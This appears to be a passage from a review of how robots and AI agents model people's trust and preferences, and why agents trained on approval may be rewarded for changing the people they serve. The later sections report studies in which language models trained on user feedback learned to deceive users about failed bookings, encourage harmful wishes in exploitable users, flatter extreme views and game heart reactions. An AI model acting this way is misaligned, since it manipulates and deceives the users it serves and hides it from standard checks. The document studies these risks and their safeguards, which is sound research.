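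Zhang and colleagues got round the interruptions by using virtual reality, where they could freeze the scene, ask their questions and start it again. Participants followed the robot through a simulated warehouse to a destination they did not know. The robot mostly took an efficient route, but at intervals it spun on the spot or set off the wrong way. The headset recorded gaze and 73 features of the face, and the simulator recorded where everybody was. The researchers then gave 120 eight-second clips to 100 human raters online, who tried to guess the follower's ratings and earned a small bonus for each correct guess. Several machine-learning models attempted the same clips. The best overall was a random forest, a method that pools the votes of many decision trees. For competence, on the five-point scale, the share of exactly correct predictions was:

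| Predictor | Face only | Movement and surroundings | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 21% | 21% | 20% |
| Human raters | 19% | 40% | 42% |
| Random forest | 33% | 52% | 52% |

People who saw only a rendering of the follower's face did no better than chance. The crude rendering may have hurt their performance, but the random forest also gained almost nothing from the face once it had the movement data. The random forest did better than the human raters on competence but not on clarity of intention, where both were right 41% of the time when they had all the information.

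Human raters and the models both did better at an easier question, whether the follower thought the robot was doing badly. Zhang and colleagues scored this with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and penalises both false alarms and missed cases. Human raters scored between 0.64 and 0.69 on the three qualities, and the models averaged 0.62 on people whose data they had never seen. The two tests used different clips, so these scores do not establish who is better. The claim that machines outperform people here is based on the exact ratings.

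The researchers also persuaded 45 passers-by to follow a physical robot in two indoor spaces at Yale University. When predicting competence for new people, a model trained on those encounters scored 0.61, and one trained only in virtual reality scored 0.56. The standard deviations were 0.34 and 0.41, so the predictions were good for some people and poor for others, though each person supplied only about five examples. Faces were often hidden from the robot's cameras, and the researchers recommend working on body tracking first.

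The success of the movement data may not mean that a predictor has learned much about the individual follower. The data includes the follower's position and gaze, but also the robot's path and goal, and nearly everybody thinks poorly of a guide that spins on the spot. A predictor could therefore do fairly well by learning how people in general rate each kind of behaviour, but it would then fail on followers with unusual opinions. Comparing it with a predictor given only the robot's path would show how much the follower's behaviour adds.

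*A Causal Approach to Predicting and Improving Human Perceptions of Social Navigation Robots* (Diehl, Tsoi and colleagues, 2026) uses the same recordings to study how a robot should correct a bad impression. The researchers point out that high ratings might correlate with the follower standing close to the robot, although moving the person closer would not raise the ratings. They therefore built a causal network, in which arrows run from the robot's turning and its progress towards the goal to perceived competence, and from there to how the follower moves. They drew the arrows themselves and used the data to estimate their strengths. When the network predicts a low rating, the method searches for the smallest change in the robot's motion that should produce a high one. In an online evaluation, the changed motions raised the perceived competence of poor behaviour by 83%.

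That is a stronger result than another correct prediction, because it comes from testing what happens when the robot acts on the estimate. The network's F1 score of 0.78 for competence isn't directly comparable with Zhang and colleagues' lower figures, because the two teams used different cutoffs: Diehl and colleagues counted a neutral rating as low. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (2026) observes that earlier work had mainly used perceived competence to evaluate robots and had not used it to guide them while they moved.

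Physiological signals are another possible source of evidence about a person's mental state. Tsoi and colleagues mention heart rate, electrical activity in the brain, and pulse measured with a light sensor. They suggest recording these in the laboratory alongside data from the robot's own sensors, so that a robot could later rely on its cameras alone. This is still only a proposal. Bodily signals also raise privacy concerns and are hard to interpret without context, since a heart can race from fear or from climbing the stairs. Ahlberg and colleagues similarly criticize robots that learn by keeping their users in a good mood, because those systems have relied on noisy emotion detectors and ignored context. When a robot is rewarded based on a detector's output, the detector's errors become part of the robot's goal, so a robot whose detector mistakes polite smiles for pleasure will learn to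 elicit polite smiles.

### Predicting whether a person will adapt

Roboticists had modeled how people adapt to a robot well before the co-adaptive proposal. In *Human-robot mutual adaptation in collaborative tasks*, Nikolaidis, Hsu and Srinivasa (2017) describe a person and a robot carrying a table through a door. The task goes better if the robot faces the door, because its forward sensor can then detect what is ahead. A person who doesn't know about the sensor may prefer to turn the table the other way, and the table does not move while the two try to turn it in different directions.

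In the bounded-memory adaptation model, a person follows one of a few strategies at any moment. The person remembers the last few steps and notices which strategy the robot has mostly been following. They switch to it with probability $\alpha$ and keep their own with probability $1-\alpha$. The robot cannot observe $\alpha$, which represents the person's adaptability. It starts by treating the values 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 as equally likely, and learns by insisting on its own strategy for a while.

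Suppose the person sees the robot insist and refuses to switch. A refusal has probability $1-\alpha$, so Bayes' rule multiplies the five equal probabilities by 1, 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. Rescaled to sum to 1, they become 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the robot's average estimate of $\alpha$ drops from 0.5 to 0.25. A second refusal lowers it to about 0.17. If the person had switched at the first opportunity, the estimate would have risen to 0.75. This calculation ignores the occasional random actions that the full model allows for. The robot weighs the chance that the person will switch against the time lost in deadlock, and gives way when insisting is no longer worth it. In a simulated run with a completely stubborn person, it gave way after two steps.

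The main experiment had 69 online participants, who pressed buttons to turn the table and watched videos of the result. The researchers told them the table started at an angle that made the worse strategy look closer, and excluded anyone who initially preferred the robot's strategy. One group worked with the adaptive robot, another with a robot that always insisted on its own strategy, and a third with a robot that learned the person's preference by swapping roles with them. Of those who worked with the adaptive robot, 57% ended up using its better strategy, compared with 26% of those whose robot had learned their preference. Participants also rated the adaptive robot as more trustworthy than the one that always insisted, but their satisfaction with the two did not differ significantly.

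A pilot with 30 other people exposed a weakness in the researchers' assumption that people remember only one step. In 23% of the samples, the person and the robot kept switching strategies at the same time, so they still didn't match. When the person went back to their original strategy, the robot mistook this for the person giving in. The researchers fixed this by assuming a three-step memory instead.

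The researchers expected stubborn people to trust the adaptive robot more over repeated tasks and then become more willing to adapt, but a follow-up experiment with 43 people did not support this. Another follow-up, with 58 people, confirmed that those who refused to adapt when carrying the table were also less likely to give way to a robot in a hallway. So adaptability carries over somewhat from one task to another, as one would expect of a fairly stable trait.

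In the model, a person's strategy changes during the task but $\alpha$ stays fixed, and nothing represents a change in what the person wants. Some participants explained their behaviour in the hallway, but the model records only whether they switched. One wrote, "I thought it would be easier that I switched." Another stood firm because they expected the robot to give way, so this person was also modelling the robot.

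*Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (2017) later extended the approach to devices that a person and a robot steer together. *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017) summarises experiments in carrying, navigation and shared steering. It reports that teams performed better with mutual adaptation than with one-way adaptation, and that trust ratings were comparable.

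### Predicting trust

Chen and colleagues' model, the trust-POMDP, lets the hidden variable itself move. Trust $\theta$ stands in for the whole history of the interaction, and it changes according to the latest outcome $e$, such as a bottle moved successfully or a glass dropped:

$$\theta_{t+1}\sim\mathcal{N}(k_e\theta_t+c_e,\ \sigma_e).$$

Each kind of outcome has its own coefficients $k_e$ and $c_e$, and $\sigma_e$ allows for variation between people. Trust then determines how likely the person thinks the robot is to succeed with a particular object. If that estimate is $q$, the probability that the person lets the robot go ahead is

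$$P(\text{let})=S\big(q\,r_{\text{success}}+(1-q)\,r_{\text{failure}}\big),\qquad S(x)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}.$$

The expression in brackets is the expected number of points from letting the robot try, and $S$ converts it into the probability that the person does so, which is 50% when the expected number is zero. For the wine glass, success earns 3 points and failure loses 9. Someone who thinks the robot has a 90% chance of success expects to gain 1.8 points and lets it try with probability 86%. Someone who thinks the chance is 60% expects to lose 1.8 points and lets it try with probability 14%. For a bottle, success earns 1 point and failure loses none, so the same two people let the robot try with probabilities of 71% and 65%. Trust affects the decision much less for a bottle than for the glass, which is why the robot moves the bottles first.

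Chen and colleagues fitted the model to usable data from 222 people online. Participants watched videos of the robot reaching for each object, chose whether to step in, saw the outcome and answered Muir's questions. Trust rose after successes and fell after failures, and it fell further when it had been high. In the later experiments, early successes also raised trust more than the same successes later on.

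The evidence that trust explains people's choices is weaker than the robot's good results suggest. Chen and colleagues compared their model with one in which each person's estimate of the robot's chance of success never changes. The trust model fitted better, with a log-likelihood of −153.37 against −156.40, but it had at least three more coefficients, and the Akaike criterion, a common penalty for extra coefficients, would cancel almost all of that advantage. In the experiments, people intervened far less when the robot moved the bottles first than when it began with the glass, yet average trust did not differ significantly between the two groups. Chen and colleagues suggest that averaging, and the extra weight of early successes, may have hidden a difference. Moving the bottles first clearly worked, but it is less clear that it worked by changing trust as the questionnaire measures it.

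*Getting to Know One Another* (2020) extended the model so that the person and the robot each form beliefs about the other's intentions and capabilities. Correcting both sets of beliefs improved team performance and trust. *Trust-Aware Motion Planning for Human-Robot Collaboration under Distribution Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) used a trust-POMDP to plan a route for a robot whose human supervisor can take over, and again measured trust with Muir's questionnaire.

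A model of trust also needs an assumption about how people act when they distrust the robot. *ToP-ToM* (2023) describes earlier work that compared two such assumptions, that the person ignores the robot's advice or that they do the opposite. A robot that expects people to do the opposite has a reason to recommend the action it doesn't want them to take. *ToP-ToM* reports that robots with such models could manipulate people in ways that harm the long-term relationship. A wrong assumption about people can therefore affect the robot's actions as well as its predictions.

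### When the person is modelling the robot

In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the paperclip-and-staple game described earlier, a person can teach well only if they know what the robot currently believes. Versions of the game that model teaching have usually assumed that the person knows this. *Belief-Driven Value Alignment for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Li, Shi and colleagues, AAAI 2026) instead models the person as holding a belief about the robot's belief and revising it by watching the robot act.

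The revision tracks the robot's hidden belief with a particle filter, which keeps 100 guesses at what that belief is. After each move, the algorithm updates every guess as the robot would have updated its own belief, gives more weight to the guesses that predicted the robot's action, and resamples so that the better guesses become more common. The person then picks actions that are informative given the robot's estimated belief. For example, if the robot already leans towards the right recipe, the person doesn't need to signal it again and can use the next ingredient to clarify something else.

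Li and colleagues tested this in two small simulated worlds. In ChefWorld, the robot uses the human's choice of ingredients to infer which dish the human is making. In GridWorld, it infers which points on a grid the human likes or dislikes. The method identified the human's preferences better than three earlier algorithms and earned the highest rewards in the larger versions of ChefWorld.

The humans were also simulated, and they chose actions by the rule the robot assumed, in which better actions are more likely and a parameter $\beta$ sets how much more likely. With $\beta$ at 0.5, the simulated human acted too randomly for the robot to learn anything stable. At higher settings the two sets of beliefs converged, after about 260 steps at $\beta=1$ and about 80 at $\beta=10$. However, the robot's final estimate of the human's preferences was less accurate at $\beta=10$ than at $\beta=5$.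 Convergence does not guarantee that the robot is right, since a person can know exactly what a robot believes about them even when those beliefs are wrong.

Two features limit what this approach offers for co-adaptation. The human's preferences never change, as in the original game, and only the simulated human uses the particle filter. The robot still plans as if the human knew its belief exactly. With a real person in the kitchen, the person's actual behavior would replace the simulated human's half of the algorithm, so the improvement would depend on people tracking a robot's beliefs about as well as the filter does with 100 weighted guesses.

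### Agents that infer goals from conversation

An assistant built on a language model usually relies on the conversation and, increasingly, on notes from earlier sessions, which the system retrieves when they seem relevant. It usually has no explicit probability distribution over its user's state. For the programmer who slowly hands over more work, a note might record that the user wants to approve every change. People can read and correct such a note more easily than a belief over $\theta$. But unless the designers add a date and a degree of confidence, the assistant will give the note the same weight in the tenth month as on the day it was written.

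Zhu and colleagues reviewed 106 papers on people and agents and drew 14 design principles from them. One is that an agent should remember the user's goals and values as well as past actions, and periodically use experience to update the guidance it follows. Another is that the agent should track users through their behaviour during the interaction, because reports collected at the start go out of date. They cite evidence that a person's earlier interactions predict trust-related behaviour better than personality surveys do, and that bad experiences can make people cautious enough to turn down cooperation that would help them. This advice is sensible, but it includes no measure of how often an assistant's notes about a person's values are right.

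Such a measure is hard to get because nobody has a reliable record of a real user's values to check the notes against. Developers can instead have another language model play the user from a written profile. The profile then serves as an answer key, and thousands of conversations cost little. The drawback, as in Li and colleagues' experiments, is that a simulated user has whatever goal the profile assigns and usually keeps it to the end of the test. It won't show the drift that Newman and colleagues found in real people unless someone writes that in, which requires already having a theory of how people drift. That theory could be wrong. In the table-carrying pilot, real people violated a reasonable assumption about memory within the first 30 participants.

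### One behaviour, several explanations

All these methods infer something hidden from what people do or say, and this inference has a limit that more data cannot remove. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann describe the limit in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2018). They model a person as a reward function, which represents what the person wants, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour and so contains all the person's biases and mistakes. An observer who sees only the behaviour cannot tell whether a chess player who loses in ten moves is a weak player who wants to win or a strong one who wants to lose.

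For any behaviour and any reward function, some planner would turn that reward function into that behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot rule out any set of values. Armstrong and Mindermann show that choosing the simplest explanation does not solve the problem, because some absurd explanations are about as simple as the sensible one. For example, a plausible account of a person can be altered so that they want the opposite of everything they wanted before, but always choose what serves those new wants worst. The altered account predicts identical behaviour and is barely longer. An observer therefore needs assumptions about what people are like that cannot come from the behaviour itself.

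Suppose we apply Chen and colleagues' formula to a kitchen robot. In March, its owner lets it carry the wine glasses 86% of the time, which fits someone who thinks it succeeds 90% of the time and counts a success as a gain of 3 and a broken glass as a loss of 9. By June, the owner lets it carry them only 14% of the time. The owner may have lost confidence and now put the robot's chance of success at 60%, which makes the expected gain $0.6\times3-0.4\times9=-1.8$. Or the owner may trust the robot as much as before but now count a breakage as a loss of 45, which gives $0.9\times3-0.1\times45=-1.8$. Both explanations predict the same behaviour with the glasses, so the robot can't tell which is right by watching that behaviour for longer.

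| What changed by June | Owner's estimate of success | Loss from a breakage | Lets the robot carry | Best response if the robot really succeeds 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trust | 60% | 9 | 14% | Show that it is reliable, then carry the glasses |
| Stakes | 90% | 45 | 14% | Leave the glasses to the owner |

If trust has fallen, the owner is underestimating the robot and would gain from a demonstration, but if the stakes have risen, the owner's judgement is already correct. If the robot mistakes higher stakes for lost trust and demonstrates its ability until the owner puts its chances of success at 98%, it will carry the glasses again about 88% of the time, and the owner will lose an average of 1.8 points per trip.

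The higher stakes could also have more than one source. The owner may have learned that the glasses are out of production, a new belief that the robot could usefully correct if it were false. Or the owner may have come to care more about keeping things safe, which is closer to a change in values and involves no mistake to correct. Anthropic found that experienced users of its coding assistant used automatic approval more and also interrupted more, which could have the same kinds of explanation.

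Designers can narrow the possible explanations by fixing some of the unknowns. Chen and colleagues told participants how many points each outcome was worth, so the stakes were known and trust could account for the remaining differences in behavior. A household robot has no such list, but it could watch whether its owner lets it carry a cheap cup, where success gains 1 and failure loses 1 under either explanation. An owner who has lost trust would let it carry the cup 55% of the time, and one who has not would do so 69% of the time. Being allowed to carry the cup once therefore shifts even odds only to about 56 to 44 in favor of the owner still trusting the robot, so the robot needs many such observations. It also has to know how the same level of trust translates into expectations about cups and about glasses, which Chen and colleagues' model estimates separately for each object. Asking the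 owner "Is it my grip, or is it these glasses?" would be quicker, though people's answers to such questions aren't always reliable.

### Standards that move while people judge

Asking people what they want is also difficult because they often work it out by looking at what they are given. *Data-Prompt Co-Evolution* (Lee and Kahng, 2026) discusses criteria drift, Shankar and colleagues' term for how users' standards for judging a model's outputs change as they interact with those outputs. For example, a programmer may at first accept any function that runs, then decide after reading a dozen that clear error messages matter too. The programmer's early approvals then no longer reflect their current standard.

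Lee and Kahng study people who build applications on language models by writing instructions for them. Five practitioners they interviewed said they kept revising their instructions as real users raised cases nobody had foreseen. "For two months, all I did was tweak and tune prompts," one said. Lee and Kahng's system has people mark a wrong output and write down why it is wrong. It then generates similar cases for them to judge, and uses their judgements to revise the instructions and add to a set of tests. In a controlled study with 16 participants, the system produced more detailed instructions and more consistent changes in the model's behaviour than a baseline system.

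Written reasons ought to help with the identification problem, since "too blunt for a new customer" narrows the explanations far more than a bare rejection. But the system keeps every judgement and uses them all to guide an automatic judge of later outputs. If the person's standards have changed, the early judgements will bias the judge towards the old standards. An assistant could check for this by showing the programmer one of the first functions they approved, without saying that they had approved it. If they reject it and others from the same week, the assistant should give the older approvals less weight. The check would not show whether the programmer has discovered a standard they would have endorsed all along or has grown used to the way the assistant writes code.

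## Why an agent may be rewarded for changing the person it serves

If a coding assistant is rewarded each time a programmer approves its code, its reward rises whether the code improves or the programmer just gets used to it. If some ways of writing make the programmer easier to please later, training on approvals can favour those ways, even if nobody at the company intends or notices this.

### A reward function that can move

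Carroll and colleagues wrote the problem down as a dynamic-reward Markov decision process, or DR-MDP:

$$\langle S,\Theta,A,T,\{R_\theta\}\rangle.$$

$S$ and $A$ are the sets of world states and agent actions, as before. $\Theta$ is the set of cognitive states the person can be in. A cognitive state $\theta$ includes anything that affects how they judge events, such as tastes, beliefs and moods. The transition function $T(s',\theta'\mid s,\theta,a)$ covers changes in both the world and the person. Each $\theta$ has its own reward function $R_\theta$, so the same dinner can have a reward of 5 when the person is in one cognitive state and −5 when they are in another.

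Because the scores can conflict, the model doesn't settle what the agent should maximise. Recommender systems trained by reinforcement learning usually maximise real-time reward, in which the person's current state sets each score:

$$R_{\theta_0}(s_0,a_0,s_1)+R_{\theta_1}(s_1,a_1,s_2)+\dots+R_{\theta_{H-1}}(s_{H-1},a_{H-1},s_H).$$

$H$ is the horizon, the number of steps that count. Clicks fit this real-time rule because a click records what the user wanted when they clicked. Carroll and colleagues compare the real-time rule with seven others, which differ in whose judgement counts when a person changes.

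To say that an agent influenced someone, one has to say compared with what. The comparison here is the inaction baseline, the course the person would take under a policy $\pi_{\text{noop}}$ that always does nothing. If $\xi^\theta$ is the sequence of the person's cognitive states, a policy $\pi$ influences the person when

$$P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi)\neq P(\xi^\theta\mid\pi_{\text{noop}}).$$

An objective creates an influence incentive if every optimal policy influences the person. If one optimal policy leaves the person on the course they would have taken had the agent done nothing, there is no incentive, because the agent can do as well as possible without influencing them.

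The definition counts good changes as well as bad ones, so a successful maths tutor has an influence incentive too. It also ignores the size of a change. Choosing the baseline takes more judgement than one might expect from the formula. The baseline is supposed to represent life without the system, but a robot that stands still while the cook struggles with a heavy pot is not the same as no robot. The definition would treat the cook's resulting loss of trust as natural. A news feed has no obvious way of doing nothing. In their clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat showing ordinary news as inaction, which they concede is somewhat arbitrary.

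### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In their main example, an AI system can expose a man called Bob to conspiracy theories or do nothing. Exposure turns him into a conspiracy theorist by the next step, and if the system then does nothing he returns to his original views. Under his original preferences exposure costs 100 and inaction is worth 0. Once converted, he values each further exposure at 100. Exposing him at every step for $H$ steps therefore earns

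$$-100+100(H-1)=100(H-2).$$

Over one step, the system loses 100 by converting Bob. Over two steps, converting him earns the same as doing nothing, so the system has no incentive to do it under the definition. Over three or more steps, conversion earns more than doing nothing, and every optimal policy converts Bob. Over ten steps, conversion earns 800.

Tsoi and colleagues' model has no final step and discounts later rewards by $\gamma$. With that change, the total discounted reward for conversion is $-100+100\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is positive when $\gamma$ is above 0.5. Designers usually set $\gamma$ to 0.9 or more.

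The original Bob would never want to see this material, even if he became a conspiracy theorist, but the converted Bob always wants to see it. Over ten steps, the real-time rule counts the original Bob's judgement once and the converted Bob's nine times.

Carroll and colleagues argue that defending the rule on the grounds that Bob really gains 100 at each step assumes that well-being adds up over time and that scores from a person's earlier and later selves are comparable. Philosophers dispute both assumptions. The paper also imagines the original Bob learning how the scores are summed. He could strengthen his objection until it outweighed everything that came later, but the converted Bob could then raise his own scores, and neither would have a reason to stop. The argument against the rule is even stronger for a system trained on clicks, because a user who clicks twice as often after a change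 isn't necessarily twice as well off.

### What a long horizon does

Converting Bob increases total reward because a one-time loss leads to a lasting gain. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version of this result for a simple class of DR-MDPs, in which the person has two possible cognitive states, every outcome is certain, and one action moves the person permanently from one state to the other. If the agent can earn a higher average reward per step after the change than it ever could without it, maximising real-time reward creates an influence incentive once the horizon is long enough. Bob falls slightly outside the theorem because he can change back, but the same arithmetic applies.

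If changing the person reduces the agent's reward by $C$ in total and afterwards adds $g$ per step, the change increases total reward when more than $C/g$ steps remain. A change that loses 50 and gains only 0.1 per step makes up the loss after 500 steps, so making a person slightly easier to please can be enough. The theorem doesn't show how many steps this would take with real people, or whether a training method would discover the change.

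### Why a short horizon is not a cure

An agent that plans only one or two steps ahead has no incentive to convert Bob, so some researchers have recommended keeping agents short-sighted. The standard counterexample is clickbait, which a short-sighted agent would favor because it increases engagement now, even though it leaves users disillusioned with the feed and lowers engagement later.

Suppose a trusting user gives a reward of 2 for an ordinary article and 3 for clickbait, but after seeing clickbait once, never gives more than 1 for anything. An agent that plans only one step ahead starts with clickbait and earns $3+9\times1=12$ over ten steps. An agent that plans all ten steps shows ordinary articles until the last step, when clickbait can no longer reduce later rewards, and earns $9\times2+3=21$. These numbers are invented, but Carroll and colleagues' version has the same best policy.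 They report that avoiding clickbait was one reason YouTube explored longer planning horizons.

A longer horizon makes more kinds of influence possible, because an agent cannot learn a ten-step strategy from three-step episodes. It also gives the agent more time to recover any reward it lost by influencing the person. But if the influence does damage that eventually lowers the reward, a longer horizon lets the agent take that damage into account.

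A cooking game illustrates the first two. A robot and a person make soup together, and each dish needs three onions and one plate. The person starts out caring only about delivering plates, but grows to enjoy whatever task they do. Each dish gives three enjoyable moments to someone who likes handling onions, but only one to someone who likes handling plates. Under the real-time rule, the robot can therefore gain by standing in front of the plates until the person gives up and starts on the onions. Each onion delivered moves the person half of the remaining way towards caring only about onions, so three onions take them seven-eighths of the way. A robot that considers only its next move has no reason to start blocking the plates.

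The effects can also combine so that neither lengthening nor shortening the horizon is reliably safe. In another of Carroll and colleagues' constructions, leaving the person alone earns 1 per step. Influencing them earns −10 in each of the first two steps, then 9, 8, 7 and so on into negative numbers. Influence therefore earns more in total only for horizons of 6 to 15 steps. A designer who cut the horizon from 30 steps to 10 as a precaution would create an incentive to influence the person.

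### Simulated users

Even if an objective creates an incentive, training might not find the policy that exploits it. Some early evidence comes from a simulated recommender system that David Krueger and colleagues published in 2020. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) used it again. The simulation has ten types of user and ten types of article. Neural networks choose which articles to show and earn a reward of 1 for each click. Users who click become more likely to return, and all users become more interested in the topics they are shown. Every ten steps, copies of the most successful networks replace the least successful.

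This replacement matters because each network learns only from immediate clicks and looks short-sighted, but selection between networks also favours those whose past choices have made their users easier to predict. Users' preferences drifted over the 2,000 steps, and drifted more slowly when the researchers stopped crediting the networks for changes in preference. This slowdown is stronger evidence of exploitation than the drift itself, because the researchers wrote the rule that exposure increases interest.

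Language models gave more striking results. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. They repeatedly collected its conversations with simulated users, kept the ones that got an especially good or bad rating, and trained it towards the good and away from the bad. Other language models played the users. The roughly 128,000 starting prompts came from four settings:

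| Setting | What earned approval | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy-style talk | Support for a harmful wish, such as using drugs | To encourage the wish |
| Booking a trip | No mention of an error in the booking tool | To say the booking had worked, or to talk the user out of it |
| Advice on a risky first step | A user who took the step and enjoyed it | To leave out the drawbacks |
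| Political questions | Agreement with the user | To agree with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training. Williams and colleagues then made the therapy setting more realistic by having only 2% of users reward harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise those users from their backgrounds and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity didn't reveal the difference. Larger models, up to Google's Gemma 2 with 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

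Attempts to prevent this had mixed results. Adding safety data did little in the therapy setting, even when it made up three quarters of the training set. Using a second model to veto harmful conversations often helped. In the booking setting, though, the veto stopped the first model from lying about failed bookings, but that model learned to discourage users from travelling instead, which is harder to catch.

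The results from Williams and colleagues are strong evidence that models trained on approval learn to find exploitable users, but much weaker evidence that they learn long plans for changing people. In the therapy and political settings, each conversation had a single reply, so the model exploited what the user already wanted and had no later reward to gain from changing it. The advice setting comes closer to changing the user, because the model steered the user into an action that then improved the model's ratings, though over only two turns. When the researchers tried horizons of up to ten steps, training became unstable and harm did not rise significantly. No real people took part in the experiments.

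### Systems trained on the approval of real users

Meta has since published results from live products. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained a model to predict which chatbot replies would get a heart emoji, a reaction that users give to about 0.1% of messages. They used its predictions as part of the reward for a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, alongside scores for helpfulness and safety, and then randomly assigned real users to one of three versions:

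| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

People often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing a goodbye were twice as likely as average to get one. The trained models said goodbye more often and asked about half as many follow-up questions. The version with the highest weight sometimes kept saying goodbye to users who had not finished. The models' tone also became more cheerful. Hearts rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where an agent's influence on a person could matter a good deal. However, Han and colleagues counted reactions and did not measure whether users' preferences changed.

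A second group at Meta optimised for engagement itself. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 successive versions of a model that plays characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They tested eight versions for seven days each against the one in use, and seven of the eight increased engagement. The largest gains were 8.8% in what they call breadth and 19.4% in depth. The twelfth version failed, even though a reward model preferred its replies to the previous version's 70.7% of the time on user traffic. Real users' engagement hardly changed in breadth and fell 2.9% in depth. Training had moved the model outside the range where the reward model's predictions were reliable. The team now treats win rates above 65% as a warning.

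Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators because they found users' reactions too noisy. They also predicted whether a user would give a thumbs-up or keep chatting, but used these predictions only to select training examples. The study therefore tests training on approval less directly than Han and colleagues' experiment does. A week is also too short to show much about lasting changes in taste. Both systems use Llama 3 models, which are well behind the strongest ones in use today.

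*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) helps explain why approval so readily produces flattery. It studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, the usual way of training chatbots on people's preferences, and proves that sycophancy increases when sycophantic answers are overrepresented among the answers that score highest before optimisation. For example, if a model goes along with a user's mistake in 20% of its answers but in 40% of its highest-scoring ones, training it towards high scores will raise the overall rate above 20%. Developers could check for this pattern before optimisation. Agreement can also influence a user without changing their belief, since they might have given up the mistake if the assistant had not endorsed it.

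The live experiments therefore support the part of the argument that training on approval raises approval, with some of the gain coming from tricks. This work has not tested whether such training also makes users easier to please over months.

### The case for modelling influence

Tsoi and colleagues argue that, because of dangers like this, an agent should explicitly model the person's mental state and use that model to plan. Their argument has three premises.

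The first premise is that agents influence people whatever their designers intend. This is hard to deny for trust, since even a longer wait before an answer was associated with lower trust in experiments by Maehigashi and Yamada. The premise is plausible for lasting values, but the evidence so far comes mostly from simulations.

The next premise is that an agent can exploit influence that nobody modelled. Williams and colleagues' results support this well, because their training method had no component that predicted how users would change. It sampled replies and made the ones that earned approval more likely. Similarly, nobody at Meta specified that goodbyes earn hearts. Carroll and colleagues argue more generally that a person's reactions are part of the environment, so a system that learns to earn reward has to learn about them in some form. They compare leaving influence out of the model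 to "fairness through unawareness", the idea that a decision system becomes fair if it never receives data on race or sex. That idea is discredited because other data usually carries the same information.

The remaining premise, that designers can constrain influence only if they model it, is true of limits on how much a person changes but too strong for safeguards in general. Tsoi and colleagues write that safeguards such as a limit on changes in trust are "impossible to enforce when influence remains implicit", but designers can also restrict what the agent does. When Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became much less effective at promoting conspiracy theories, and the instruction required no model of anyone's beliefs. Han and colleagues limited the goodbye trick by giving hearts less weight.

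The premises also do not determine who should use the model. For example, a company could estimate its users' trust to audit an agent without letting the agent use those estimates in its planning.

### An objective that is blind to the person's change

The opposing worry is that an explicit model of the person gives the agent the means to plan its influence. Chen and colleagues' robot, which used a model of trust to plan deliberate failures, is some evidence for this. Williams and colleagues, by contrast, used model-free training and found no significant increase in harm with ten-step horizons. An agent with a good model of the person could work out a plan for influencing them without having to discover it by chance.

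Farquhar and colleagues propose removing the reward for such plans. They call part of the environment delicate if it is hard to say what state it should be in and easy to do harm by deliberately changing it. A user's political beliefs are an example. They would rather give the agent no incentive to change these beliefs than penalise particular changes, because designers would first have to write down which beliefs are desirable before they could set the penalties.

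Their tool is a causal diagram, in which arrows run from the agent's action to whatever it affects and on to the reward. There can be a direct incentive to control a user's preferences only if some path leads from the action through those preferences to the reward. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) connects such paths to intention, proving that, under its definition, an agent intentionally causes an outcome only if a path of this kind runs through it. A path-specific objective cuts the path. It scores an action $a$ by

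$$\mathcal{U}_{\pi,\;\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\;a},$$

the total reward when the agent takes $a$ and then follows policy $\pi$, but with the delicate state $\mathbf{Z}$ following the course it would have taken under a default action $\bar a$. The designers can estimate that course by simulating a trusted policy or by assuming a rule for how preferences normally develop. If they expect little change, they can also just hold the state fixed.

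Farquhar and colleagues illustrate this with an agent fetching an ice cream before it melts. The long route earns a reward of 1 and the short route earns 10, but a person is standing on the short route, beside a river. An ordinary agent pushes the person into the river and takes the short route. The path-specific objective scores every plan as if the person were still standing there, so pushing gains nothing and the agent takes the long route.

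The same method protects Bob, because when the calculation keeps his preferences at their original values, three exposures score −300 and doing nothing scores 0.

Under this scheme, the agent may still observe the delicate state and respond to it, and the designers need a causal model of that state to compute the objective. Both sides therefore require somebody to model the person, but they disagree about whether the agent should be rewarded for changing that person.

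### Testing the two proposals

Blindness removes an agent's direct incentive to change a person, but the agent can still change them. In the recommender simulation, all three ways of estimating the default course slowed the drift in users' preferences but did not stop it, with little loss of accuracy and less than 15% more training time. An accurate recommender keeps showing people what they already like, and in this simulation that makes them like it more. Even random recommendations caused some drift. For the method to be safe, the delicate state must also be stable, meaning that actions not aimed at changing it are unlikely to do harm. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that political preferences might be fairly stable, since they already withstand competing pressures, but they know of no way to prove stability in general.

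Their objective also lets the agent respond to accidents, which is sensible in the river example but less so in Bob's. If the person falls into the river for some other reason, the agent may as well take the short way. But suppose the system shows Bob conspiracy theories once by mistake, and he becomes a conspiracy theorist. At the next step, the calculation starts from his new preferences, and each exposure scores 100. The system had no incentive to convert him, but it now has an incentive to keep showing him the material that keeps him converted.

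This is why Carroll and colleagues define influence incentives more broadly, to include side effects. By their definition, an objective that rewarded only random behaviour could still create an influence incentive if random behaviour changed people. Under the causal-diagram definition, there is no incentive in that case, because that definition only covers cases where the agent gains by changing the person. Someone worried about what will happen to the person needs the broader definition.

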